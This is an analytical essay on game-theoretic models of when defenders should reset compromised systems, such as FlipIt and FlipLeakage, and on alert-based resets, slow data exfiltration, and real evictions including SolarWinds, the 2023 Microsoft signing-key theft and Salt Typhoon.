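FlipLeakage, by Farhang and Grossklags, gives the attacker both a one-time reward and a continuing one. The defender resets at fixed intervals of length δ, and the attacker sees each reset and immediately starts a new attack. The attacker's access then grows steadily until the compromise is complete, which takes a length of time that neither side knows in advance. The attacker receives the one-time reward on completion. For example, it may have recorded encrypted messages for months and can now read them all. It then earns more for each day it keeps control, until the next reset.

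A reset leaves a fraction α of this access in place. Because the defender can't know α, Farhang and Grossklags treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose a full compromise takes 20 days and half of the attacker's access survives a reset. If the defender resets every 30 days, the attacker starts each interval with 50% of the system, has all of it by day 20 and holds it for the last 10 days. The defender's share falls from 50% to zero over the first 20 days, which is equivalent to 5 days of full control. If the defender resets every 10 days, the attacker's share stays between 25% and 50%, so the attacker never completes the compromise and the defender has the equivalent of 6.25 days of full control out of every 10.

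In general, the time to a full compromise is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 1/λ. If a reset costs the equivalent of c units of time in control, the defender's average payoff is

(1/δ) × [(1 − e^(−λδ))/(4λ) − c] + ¾ × e^(−λδ) − ¾ × λδ × Γ(0, λδ),

where Γ(0, x) is the integral of e^(−t)/t from x to infinity. The game has three possible outcomes:

- If some interval gives the defender a positive payoff and attacks are cheap enough, the defender uses the best such interval and the attacker attacks after every reset.
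- If some interval gives the defender a positive payoff but attacks cost too much, no equilibrium exists without randomising, for the same reason as in the four-week game.
- If no interval gives the defender a positive payoff, the defender never resets, and the attacker attacks once and keeps the system.

At an attack rate λ of 0.3, a full compromise takes 3.3 time units on average. Farhang and Grossklags report that the defender should then reset every 0.87 units at a reset cost of 0.2, every 1.47 units at a cost of 0.4, and never at a cost of 0.7 or above. Their derivative contains mistakes. Maximising their payoff formula directly gives intervals of 0.88 and 1.57 units for the first two costs, with payoffs of 0.37 and 0.20. At a cost of 0.7, the defender still earns a payoff of 0.06 by resetting every 2.9 units, and resets stop being worthwhile only at a cost of about 0.92.

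### Why a very fast attacker makes resets pointless

In FlipLeakage, a reset delays the next full compromise, but only briefly if the attacker is fast. On average, the attacker keeps half of its access after a reset and steadily regains the rest until the compromise is complete. When resets are far apart, each one therefore gains the defender the equivalent of only a quarter of the attacker's average takeover time. The best interval raises this to about 28%, because resetting before the compromise is complete leaves the attacker with less access.

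In the running example, where the defender gives up 2 days of control for each reset, no reset schedule is worthwhile if the attacker needs less than about 7 days on average to take control. That threshold would be 2 days if resets removed everything and nothing leaked during an attack.

Farhang and Grossklags also find that the defender should reset more often against a faster attacker, until the attacker is so fast that the defender should give up. Their payoff formula only partly supports this. At a reset cost of 0.3, the best interval between resets shortens from 1.6 units to 1.2 as the average time to a full compromise falls from 10 units to 2. The best interval then lengthens to 1.5 units when the average time is 1.1, and resets stop being worthwhile if the attacker is slightly faster than that.

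### What FlipLeakage omits about theft

The immediate reward appears only in the attacker's payoff. The defender loses time in control but nothing for the secret itself, so the best reset interval is the same whatever the secret is worth. The secret's value does affect whether the attacker attacks. With a reset cost of 0.2 and the best interval, an attacker who values control as much as the defender does will attack if the attack costs less than 0.35 time units plus 23% of the immediate reward. (The printed condition omits a factor of δ from one term, which these figures restore.) If the secret is worth 10 time units of control, the attacker will accept a cost of up to 2.7 units for each attempt.

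Farhang and Grossklags also assume that a full compromise takes the same time in every round. With an attack rate of 0.3 and resets every 0.87 units, there is a 77% chance that this time exceeds the reset interval and the attacker never gets the secret. If the time were drawn anew each round, the average payoffs would stay the same, but the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. Access that survives a reset adds to the attacker's payoff but never speeds up the next compromise, unlike the knowledge that the attacker retains in PLADD.

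*A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) raises another objection, that FlipLeakage needs an attacker who fully observes the defender's strategy. In the paper's own game, data leaks between virtual machines on the same physical computer, and the defender decides when to move a virtual machine to a different computer. The attacker doesn't fully observe the defender and chooses only how often to attack, and this frequency determines its chance of success.

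### How long resets delay a first theft

For a finished file, the important quantity is the time of the first theft. The games above don't give this time, so the figures below are an original calculation with illustrative averages. They use a formula from *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020), which studies tasks that start again from the beginning whenever a timer runs out. The paper's examples include computer algorithms, animals searching for food and chemical reactions.

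Let F(τ) be the probability that an attempt succeeds within the reset interval τ, and S(t) the probability that it is still unfinished after t days. The average time to the first success is

(integral of S(t) from 0 to τ) ÷ F(τ).

The integral is the average time that one attempt lasts, and 1/F(τ) is the average number of attempts.

Suppose the intruder is waiting for somebody to open a malicious attachment that exposes the file at once. Success is equally likely every day and takes 90 days on average. With complete resets every 30 days, each attempt has a 28% chance of success and lasts 25.5 days on average, and the intruder needs an average of 3.5 attempts. The average time to the theft is therefore 3.5 × 25.5, or about 90 days, the same as without resets. The resets don't delay the theft because an intruder who has waited 30 days is no closer to success than on day 1. Eliazar and Reuveni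 show that only tasks with a constant rate of success are unaffected by restarts at every interval.

Now suppose the intruder has to enter the network, obtain an administrator's password and then reach the server with the file. Each stage takes 30 days on average, with a constant rate of success, so the whole theft again takes 90 days on average without resets. But the intruder has only an 8% chance of completing all three stages within one month, and a complete reset sends it back to the first. With monthly resets, it needs 12.5 attempts on average, each lasting an average of 29 days, so the average time to complete the theft rises to about 365 days.

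| Days between resets | Average days to theft, constant rate | Average days to theft, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 90 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 121 |
| 60 | 90 | 165 |
| 30 | 90 | 365 |
| 15 | 90 | 1,040 |
| 7 | 90 | 3,930 |

With weekly resets, the three-stage theft takes almost 11 years on average. Quarterly resets delay it by only a month. The theft can also happen sooner than average. With monthly resets, the intruder has a 22% chance of getting the file within three months and a 63% chance within twelve.

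The delay also depends on how complete the resets are. If the intruder keeps its entry into the network through every reset and loses only the later stages, the average with monthly resets falls from 365 days to 135. If it keeps every stage it has completed, the average returns to 90 days.

Irregular resets delay the theft less than regular ones. If resets come at exponentially distributed intervals averaging 30 days, the three-stage theft takes 210 days on average instead of 365, because the longer gaps give the intruder time to finish. Hiding the reset dates does not help the defender, since this intruder starts again after every reset.

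Restarts can even speed up a task, and according to Eliazar and Reuveni, some restart interval will do so whenever the standard deviation of the completion time is greater than its average. Suppose half of the ways into a network lead to the file in 10 days on average and the other half in 170 days, and the intruder can't tell which kind it has found. The average is 90 days, but it falls to 33 if monthly resets force the intruder to find a new way in each time, because the intruder no longer spends months on a slow route. An intruder who understood this would abandon slow routes without being forced to, so the resets would help only an intruder who is too stubborn or too cautious to start again.

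Even resets that don't delay a theft can make it more expensive. If every attempt in the running example costs $10 million, monthly resets raise the average cost of the constant-rate theft from $10 million to $35 million. The average cost of the three-stage theft rises to about $125 million. A rational thief wouldn't begin unless the file was worth more than the average cost of stealing it. These figures assume that later attempts cost as much as the first.

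### When copying takes months

In the three-stage theft, a reset destroys all the intruder's progress. An intruder who is copying a file, however, keeps whatever part has already left the network.

Suppose an intruder needs 20 days to get in each time and 100 days to copy a file. The theft takes 120 days without resets. If the defender resets the system every 30 days, the intruder can copy for only 10 days in each interval, so the theft takes ten intervals, or 300 days. If the intruder had to start copying from the beginning after each reset, it would never finish.

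| Days between resets | Days to a complete copy |
|---|---|
| No resets | 120 |
| 60 | 160 |
| 40 | 200 |
| 30 | 300 |
| 25 | 500 |
| 20 or fewer | Never |

In the running example, shortening the reset interval from 30 days to 25 lengthens the theft by 200 days and costs the defender only another 1.3% of the value of control. To choose the interval well, the defender must know how long re-entry takes. If re-entry takes 2 days instead of 20, monthly resets lengthen the theft only from 102 days to 108.

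Why would a thief copy so slowly? Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, gives a reason. The attacker is already inside the network and chooses a route out and the number of rounds over which to spread the transfer. The defender sets an alarm threshold on each network link. An alarm on the attacker's route stops the theft immediately, but the attacker keeps everything sent in earlier rounds. If it sends D units of data over n rounds, and each round has a probability p of escaping notice, it can expect to get

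(D/n) × (p + p² + … + pⁿ).

In Caulfield's main example, the attacker wants 20 units of data and obtains 1.1 on average in equilibrium, about 5.5% of the total. Its chance of getting all 20 units is therefore at most 5.5%.

A larger file hardly changes how much the attacker obtains. It mainly lengthens the transfer, from 40–50 rounds for the smaller files to 280–350 for the larger ones, because the alarms respond to the transfer rate, which the attacker keeps roughly constant. Caulfield capped transfers at 350 rounds, so the largest files might otherwise take longer. The attacker copies faster and obtains more on links whose normal traffic varies a lot.

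Caulfield's game has no resets, but a long transfer gives the defender more chances to interrupt it, which matters for files as large as AI model weights. How much an interruption helps the defender depends on the file. Half of a customer database is worth about half as much as the whole, so a thief who loses access midway still gains a lot, whereas half of an encrypted archive may be worthless. A defender could also re-encrypt the stored file with a new key at each reset. A thief who can copy only the encrypted version would then have to finish between resets, because pieces encrypted with different keys wouldn't fit together.

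### Secrets that lose value

Delaying a theft helps the defender most when the secret will soon lose value. A company's quarterly results are valuable to a trader only until the company announces them, and a plan for a product launch is valuable only until the launch. If a secret loses half its value every 90 days, the thief gets an average of 54% of the original value from the three-stage theft without resets and 25% with monthly resets. If only a complete copy is useful, the slow transfer yields 40% without resets, when it takes 120 days, and 10% with monthly resets, when it takes 300 days.

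The table gives the three-stage theft for other secrets.

| Time for the secret to lose half its value | Value left at theft, no resets | Value left at theft, monthly resets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 9% |
| 90 days | 54% | 25% |
| 1 year | 85% | 59% |
| 5 years | 97% | 88% |

Monthly resets more than halve what the thief gets from a secret that loses its value within weeks or months, but they do little to protect one that stays valuable for years. With constant-rate theft, however, the thief gets 59% of the value of a secret with a 90-day half-life whether or not the defender resets.

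This loss of value can be enough to deter a thief. Suppose a design is worth $40 million today with a half-life of 90 days, and each attempt to steal it costs $10 million. Without resets, the three-stage theft earns the thief an average of about $21 million, for a profit of $11 million. With monthly resets, it earns about $10 million, which barely covers the cost of one attempt, and most thieves would need several.

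The discounted version of FlipIt by Merlevede and colleagues comes closest to describing such a theft. In that game, an attacker who takes over and never loses control again collects all the value that remains from then on. A thief with a copy is in the same position, because no reset can stop the thief from using it. An instant theft is therefore unprofitable only if an attack costs at least the total remaining value, which is the condition already given for a system that nobody ever resets.

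Merlevede and colleagues let the cost of an attack shrink over time along with the value. This suits players who simply prefer money sooner, but breaking into a network next year won't be cheaper just because one of its secrets has gone out of date. If the cost stays the same, the attack eventually stops being worthwhile. The $40 million design reaches that point after 180 days, when its value has fallen to the $10 million cost of the attack. A defender who can keep a thief out until then has saved most of the design's value and can stop resetting to protect it.

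Falling value can also make an attacker move more often. In one of Merlevede and colleagues' examples, an attack on an undefended system takes effort worth 0.4 time units of control, and the attacker moves more often if the value falls by 70% per time unit than if it falls by 40%. When an attack takes effort worth 0.7 units, the faster decline makes the attacker move less often. A faster decline gives the attacker a reason to take the resource sooner, but also less time to gain enough from it to justify the effort. A short-lived secret may therefore attract more attempts in its first days than a lasting one, if attempts take little effort.

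The defender can sometimes make stolen data lose its value. A company can make a stolen list of machine-generated passwords worthless by replacing them all, and a stolen price list worthless by setting new prices. If the company replaces a tenth of the passwords every week, chosen at random, half of the stolen list is useless after about six and a half weeks. The company cannot do the same with the formula of a drug or the source code of a finished program, because it still needs the content that the thief copied.

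## Scheduled resets compared with resets triggered by evidence

The defenders in FlipIt reset on a schedule because they cannot tell whether a takeover has happened. Real defenders usually have some evidence, such as a login at an odd hour or an alert from an intrusion detection system (software that flags suspicious activity). Most of this evidence is weak because clean machines also set off alerts, but it can still be very useful for deciding when to reset.

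### Turning an alert into a decision

A defender's *belief* is their estimate of the probability that a machine is compromised. In the equilibrium of the running example, an attack comes every 100 days, so the belief rises by one percentage point a day after each reset. It reaches 20% when the next reset is due and averages 10%.

Suppose a compromised machine raises an alert on 30% of days and a clean one on 2%. An alert arrives when the belief is 10%. Out of 1,000 machines in this position, 100 are compromised and 30 of those raise an alert, while 900 are clean and 18 of those do. So 30 of the 48 alerts are real, and the belief jumps to 62.5%. This is Bayes' rule, which for a starting belief b gives

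new belief = 0.3 × b ÷ (0.3 × b + 0.02 × (1 − b)).

A quiet day is evidence as well. If no alert had come, the belief would have fallen from 10% to about 7%.

Should the defender reset at 62.5%? Resetting a clean machine wastes 2 days' worth of control. Leaving a compromised machine alone until its next alert costs 3.3 days on average. It is better to reset now if

3.3 × b > 2 × (1 − b),

which is true when b is above about 38%. So this alert justifies a reset. The same alert might not justify one after a long quiet spell. If attacks arrive at random with a 1% chance each day, weeks of silence hold the belief at about 2.5%, and a single alert then raises it only to 35%. The defender does slightly better to wait for a second alert.

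A fixed schedule is also a threshold rule, for a defender with no evidence. The defender's estimated probability of compromise rises steadily after each reset, and the defender resets again when it reaches 20%.

With the same 1% daily chance of attack, the best schedule that ignores alerts resets every 21 days and gives the defender a benefit of 0.80. Resetting after every alert is a cruder rule than the belief threshold. It limits the attacker's control to about 3% of the time, and its cost depends on the number of false alerts.

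| Clean days with a false alert | Average days between resets | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 34 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 17 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.75 |

If a detector raises false alerts on more than about one in 13 days when the system is clean, resetting on a fixed schedule works better than resetting after every alert. A defender who tracks the probability that the system is compromised can still use such a noisy detector by waiting for several alerts close together before resetting.

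Alerts can also deter the attacker, because a takeover that lasts 3.3 days is worth less than the attack's cost of 10. But if the attacker stays away, every remaining alert is false, and a defender who notices this will be tempted to ignore them. The defender therefore again has to make a commitment believable, this time a commitment to keep responding to alerts.

### A test on real servers

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes TOLERANCE, a system that protects a web service by running copies of it on several machines. Users accept an answer only when enough copies agree, so the service keeps working as long as not too many copies are compromised or down at once. A controller on each machine counts the alerts every minute, weights them by priority and updates the estimated probability that its copy is compromised.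 It resets the copy when that probability crosses a threshold. A second controller adds machines when too few are healthy.

Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold rule is optimal under certain conditions, the most important being that intrusions make high-priority alerts more likely. If the design also includes scheduled resets, the threshold rises as the next one approaches, because the defender gains less by acting early.

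They tested TOLERANCE on 13 servers with ten types of intrusion. Each attack began with a network scan, then guessed a weak password, exploited a published flaw, or did both. The attacker had a 10% chance of compromising each machine every minute. The table gives the results for a service that started with three machines.

| Resets | Minutes from compromise to reset | Share of minutes with a reset | Service available |
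|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 1.4 | 9% | 99% |
| Every 15 minutes | 6.1 | 6.5% | 97% |
| Every 25 minutes | 8.6 | 4% | 93% |
| Never | No reset | 0% | 8% |

According to the paper, TOLERANCE recovered an order of magnitude faster than scheduled resets, but these figures show a factor of four to six. TOLERANCE also reset machines about 40% more often than the 15-minute schedule, which explains some of its speed. Against a five-minute schedule, which is a harder test, it still recovered sooner while resetting less often. The paper's objective function treats a minute of compromise as being as bad as two resets. With that weighting and this rate of attack, the best schedule would reset every three or four minutes, which is more often than any schedule in the comparison.

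The larger doubt is that the test used scans and password guessing, which set off many alerts, and that Hammar and Stadler had fitted their model of the alerts to 25,000 samples beforehand. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password would produce far fewer alerts. The attacker in the test also never adapted to the defence. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could flood the system with false alerts to trigger needless resets, but they leave that game for later work.

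### Defenders that learn

The defender needs to know something about the attacker to set either the threshold or the calendar. Several researchers have tried to have the defender learn instead of relying on prior knowledge. The method of Zheng and colleagues tries long reset intervals first, which leaves the defender exposed while it gathers information. Its guarantee on extra loss is weaker when the interval can take any value within a range than when it comes from a short list. For a range, the bound grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so eight times as many rounds allow four times the extra loss. Pooling data from many accounts also depends on the attacks on them being independent and alike.

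*QFlip* and a 2020 successor used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. QFlip's last-move player faced opponents who moved at fixed intervals or at intervals drawn from an exponential, uniform or normal distribution. Against fixed intervals, it scored 5% to 50% better than the greedy strategy for most move costs, because the greedy player sometimes gives up after an unlucky first move. Against uniform intervals, it scored 15% better than the greedy strategy.

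QFlip learned slowly. Against an opponent who moved every 50 time steps, it needed between 8,000 and 64,000 steps to get close to the best possible score, depending on how much it experimented. Even 8,000 steps include 160 of the opponent's moves, which would take about 44 years at the running example's rate of one attack every 100 days. The researchers also gave QFlip the opponent's average rate of play in these experiments, although the algorithm can estimate it.

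Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, replaced QFlip's table of values with a neural network and gave it the defender's role. Against a single opponent, the network's inputs were the time since its own last move and the time since the opponent's last known move. It learned to match an opponent who moved every 50 steps, and it outscored up to three opponents at once. When each move took away the points earned by 4 steps of control and the opponent moved every 3 or 4 steps, the network learned never to move. This "drop out" is the correct response to an opponent who will never slow down, though Greige and Chin hoped to prevent it.

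All these opponents followed a fixed pattern, either random or regular, and the learner found out with each move when the opponent had last acted. A defender who resets a password doesn't get that information.

Later work gave the learner alerts instead. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) trained a program to find good thresholds in a simulation that used statistics from an emulated network, then evaluated it on that network. For TOLERANCE, several optimisation methods found near-optimal thresholds within an hour of computing. This is much faster than learning from the attacks themselves, but it requires recordings of intrusions that resemble future ones.

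### Experiments with people

In most organisations, people still make these decisions. For *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) recruited 310 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played one practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds against a computer. The computer moved at a fixed interval in each round, and this interval varied between 1 and 5 seconds across rounds. A move cost as much as one second of control earned. After each move, the player saw a timeline of both sides' moves so far.

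The best play is to move immediately after each of the computer's moves. Moving slightly too early is the worst mistake, because the computer takes control straight back. Under the scoring rules, perfect timing would earn nearly 30 cents a round, while a tie earned 10. The best single round paid 28 cents, but the average was 11, and most people came closer to a tie than to perfect timing.

Nochenson and Grossklags also varied what players were told beforehand. Players who were told only that the computer moved at regular intervals earned about 1.5 cents more per round than players who were told nothing. Those who were told only its average rate earned about 1.3 cents more. Players who were told both did not clearly earn more, which suggests that some of them didn't use what they had read.

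*How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (Grossklags and Reitter, 2014) added a second experiment, bringing the total to 456 players. The new players saw only the result of their latest successful move and had to remember the rest. They earned about 1.9 cents less per round, a loss larger than the gain from advance information. Players who said they enjoyed thinking hard did better from the start when they could see the history, but only after some practice when they could not.

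Grossklags and Reitter report that players gained about 2 cents with each further round, but in their regression this gain also falls with age and rises for people with unusual attitudes to risk. For a typical 30-year-old, the three terms together give a gain of only about 0.4 cents a round. In a related analysis that they summarise, players who liked risk moved too early at first and late by the end, while cautious players did the reverse.

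These experiments are weak evidence about professional defenders. A security team works with colleagues, written procedures and weeks of logs, and has far more at stake than a few cents. The players also had advantages that a security team lacks, since every move showed them what the opponent had done and the opponent moved at perfectly regular intervals. Real attackers change their habits, and Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, found adaptive attackers more challenging for human defenders than random ones. The most useful result for a security team may be that seeing the history helped the players, which is a reason to keep records of past intrusions where the people who schedule resets can see them.

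### Evict at once or watch first

When the evidence becomes conclusive, the defender has to choose between evicting the intruder immediately and watching it first. Immediate eviction stops the loss, but the defender may know about only one of several footholds. Watching may reveal the others, but the intruder keeps its access in the meantime and may notice that someone is watching.

For example, a defender might find one foothold and think there is a 50% chance of a second. In the same units as before, an eviction is equivalent to losing 2 days of control. If it misses a foothold, the intruder returns and hides better, and the defender loses another 40 days of control and needs a second eviction, an additional loss of 42 days. Evicting at once therefore has an expected loss of 2 + 0.5 × 42 = 23 days.

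Now suppose each day of watching costs a day of control and has a 10% chance of exposing the second foothold, if there is one. Another day is worthwhile as long as

belief in a second foothold × 0.1 × 42 > 1,

which requires a belief above 24%. Each fruitless day lowers the belief, and it drops below this threshold after 12 days. A defender who evicts on finding the second foothold, or after 12 days without finding it, has an expected cost of about 17.5 days instead of 23.

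This advantage is easily lost. If the intruder has a 5% chance each day of noticing and installing a new way in, the first day of watching is barely worthwhile and further days are not. Watching is also a poor choice when the intruder is close to something that a reset can't recover. If there is a 1-in-50 chance each day of losing a file worth 200 days of control, each day of watching adds an expected loss of 4 days of control, while the first day gains only about 2.

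The defender can reduce the losses while watching by limiting what the intruder can do, for example by blocking large transfers out of the network. If this cuts the daily loss to a fifth, watching remains worthwhile until the estimated probability of a second foothold falls to about 5%. However, the intruder may realize it has been detected when its transfers suddenly fail.

### When the attacker can suppress alerts

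All the calculations with alerts assume that a compromised machine still sends accurate reports. Hammar and Stadler support this assumption by running the detector and the controller on each machine in a separate layer that the attacker cannot enter. Many organisations have no such layer, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch off the software that would report the intrusion. The absence of alerts then no longer lowers the defender's belief that the machine is compromised, because a compromised machine would send no alerts either.

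Scheduled resets don't depend on alerts. The table uses the earlier example, with a 1% daily chance of attack and false alerts on 2% of clean days. The combined rules reset a machine after any alert and whenever the stated time has passed since its last reset.

| Rule | Benefit if alerts work | Benefit if the attacker suppresses them |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert, no calendar | 0.91 | 0 |
| Every alert, or after 60 days | 0.90 | 0.67 |
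| Every alert, or after 40 days | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Every alert, or after 21 days | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Calendar only, every 21 days | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without scheduled resets, the first takeover that triggers no alert lasts forever. Adding a reset after 60 days leaves the defender only 0.01 worse off when the alerts work, and saves two thirds of the system's value when they don't. Hammar and Stadler include a similar time limit in their design and say that it guarantees recovery at least as fast as in existing systems. Their test didn't examine this guarantee, because the limit was infinite in the settings they list.

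Scheduled resets are also unaffected by false alerts, whereas an attacker who can trigger false alerts on 10% of clean days lowers the benefit of resetting on every alert from 0.91 to 0.75 without taking over a single machine. Scheduled resets also help hide an eviction, because an intruder who is used to monthly password changes learns less from one more.

The 60-day limit caps the damage a silent attacker can do but does not deter the attack. An attacker who can suppress alerts and doesn't know the reset dates faces the original game, where attacks on the running example are unprofitable only if resets come more often than every 20 days. False alarms must not postpone these scheduled resets, because postponing them makes a silent takeover last longer on average and can make attacks profitable again.

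## What real evictions have required

To apply the models, a defender needs to know how long intruders stay, what a reset costs and whether it removes everything. Incident responders publish annual figures on how long intruders stay hidden, but much less about the cost of removing them, and victims often can't tell whether the removal worked.

### How long intruders stay hidden

*Dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies install on network equipment, averaged 393 days.

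The 14-day figure is a poor guide to the patient intruder in FlipIt, because it includes many criminals who want their victims to notice them. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers. These criminals also move too fast for scheduled resets to matter much. Often one group breaks in and hands access to another, which carries out the extortion. The median time for this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

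The overall median therefore depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and to North Koreans working undercover as remote IT staff. Over the same year, the share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%.

The espionage median and the BRICKSTORM average aren't directly comparable, since a few very long stays raise an average but hardly affect a median. If a spy had the same chance of discovery every day, a median of 122 days would correspond to an average of 176. The BRICKSTORM average is still more than twice that.

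If defenders relied on complete resets alone and never detected anyone, resets every 244 days would produce the same 122-day median. In the running example, where an attacker needs 10 days of control to break even on a takeover, a 122-day stay is about 12 times as long as needed.

Real stays are probably longer than these figures, which exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose investigators find 200 spies, half of whom stayed less than 122 days, but miss another 100 who have already stayed longer than that. Then only a third of the 300 stayed less than 122 days. Gizmodo reported in *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* that Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years.

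Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who finds a year-old intrusion may not be able to tell when or how it began. Dwell time excludes the period between discovery and removal, when the intruder still has control.

### Removing an intruder from a whole network

In the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service added malicious code to software that many organisations used to monitor their networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then wrote instructions for federal agencies that found further activity by the intruders in their networks. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) divides the work into preparation, eviction and follow-up.

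During preparation, staff identify which machines and accounts trust each other, because an intruder can move wherever that trust extends. They trace which systems were accessed with credentials from the infected server. Unless they can confirm that all of this access was harmless, they must assume that the intruder holds the most powerful credentials on the server. They also tighten firewalls and increase monitoring. They plan over channels outside the compromised network, since an intruder who reads the staff's email would learn when the eviction is planned.

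The eviction itself has eleven steps, and CISA told agencies to complete them in this order:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Change the password behind the network's login tickets, the passes that let users move between machines. Wait until the change has reached every server, then change it again.
3. Delete the malware and backdoors found during preparation.
4. Check the software on network devices against the manufacturers' originals and, if possible, reinstall it.
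5. Cancel any second-factor login device that nobody can account for.
6. Rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
7. Regain control of the directory that manages accounts, and give administrators dedicated machines.
8. Replace all secrets, starting with those behind remote login codes, then the passwords of administrators, services and ordinary users, and then the credentials for network devices.
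9. Cut the link to cloud services, secure the cloud administrators' accounts, then revoke every existing cloud login.
10. Restart all servers and workstations, and make computers change their own passwords within two or three days.
11. Check that every step is complete, and isolate any machine that isn't finished.

Much of this order follows from how intruders get back in. An intruder who has the secret used to make login tickets can forge a ticket for any account, so changing users' passwords first would achieve little. Changing the secret once isn't enough, because the system still accepts tickets made with the previous one. Administrators need clean machines before they get new passwords, because malware on an old machine could record a new password as they type it.

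Senior managers then decide whether they trust the result enough to reconnect. Tightening administrators' access takes about 60 more days and is likely to disrupt work. Staff also watch for the intruder to return, because it had shown "extreme patience".

More recent advice puts more emphasis on surprise. In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from the United States and twelve other countries recommend finding all of an intruder's access, where possible, before removing it all at once. Partial measures may warn the intruder, who can then hide better on that network and on others. Defenders can't carry out eleven steps at once, but disconnecting the network first has nearly the same effect because the intruder can no longer respond.

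CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that many organisations had struggled over the years to identify the right steps for an eviction and the right order for them. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a free tool that matches an intruder's methods with countermeasures and assembles them into a plan. CISA says this takes minutes, but the organisation still has to carry out the plan.

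### What an eviction costs

CISA expected step 1 to keep an agency off the internet for three to five days. It gave no dollar cost, and victims seldom publish theirs, so k0 has to be a rough estimate. If a disconnected agency can still do half of its work, three to five days offline equal 1.5 to 2.5 days of lost control. That is close to the running example's 2 days, but it leaves out labour, outside specialists and new equipment.

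An agency that evicted on the running example's 20-day schedule would be offline 15% to 25% of the time, and would start each eviction long before finishing the 60 days of work that follow the previous one. A yearly eviction would take it offline only about 1% of the time. By itself, though, a yearly reset drives out only an attacker for whom a takeover costs more than half a year of control is worth. Full evictions therefore make sense mainly as a response to evidence, and scheduled resets have to be smaller, such as replacing a key or rebuilding one server.

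Agencies that can identify every compromised machine and account may disconnect only those, which costs much less. Identifying them all is difficult because an intruder with valid passwords usually looks like an ordinary user.

A real eviction also takes time, whereas a reset in FlipIt is instant. CISA gave agencies until July 16, 2021, to finish, or 90 days from the discovery of further activity. If an agency took all 90 days to remove a spy who had already been inside for 122 days, the spy would have access for about seven months.

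### A signing key that stayed valid too long

Official inquiries usually follow failures, so the best-documented cases are not a fair sample of evictions. These cases are more useful for showing where a model's assumptions fail.

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021.

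Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, and it had no automatic alert to warn staff about the keys' age. In the terms of the models, one reset was so disruptive that the defender stopped resetting. Microsoft was already replacing its enterprise keys automatically at the time.

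The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys by hand, automated the process or received alerts about old keys. How often Microsoft needed to replace its keys depends on when the theft happened, which nobody knows. Microsoft suspects that it happened during a break-in between April and August 2021, but has no evidence that the key left its secure systems then. If the theft did happen then, replacing keys at any interval shorter than about 21 months would have made the stolen key useless before its first known use. If it happened in the spring of 2023, Microsoft would have needed to replace keys much more often. An intruder with lasting access could also have stolen the replacement key.

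The case also shows how quickly an attacker can notice a reset. When Microsoft blocked the stolen key, the group's forged tokens stopped working, which alerted the group to the reset. Microsoft saw it turn almost immediately to phishing to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's own staff had written. The alert used a log available only with a more expensive licence. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway. By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails, and replacing the key could not recover them.

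### Telecom networks that may still be compromised

In FlipIt every reset succeeds, but outsiders still can't tell whether attempts to evict the hackers behind the Chinese campaign Salt Typhoon worked. The hackers broke into at least nine US telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon, according to Senator Maria Cantwell in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*.

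AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that their networks were secure. In June 2025, Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked both companies for proof. She says that they provided none and that experts agree the carriers have not fully repaired the damage (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC to Roll Back Network Protection*). In February 2026 she accused both companies of preventing Mandiant from giving her its security assessments (Nextgov, *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*, 2026). Total Telecom noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly. A company can have ordinary legal reasons for withholding such a report, so withholding one is weak evidence that the hackers are still inside.

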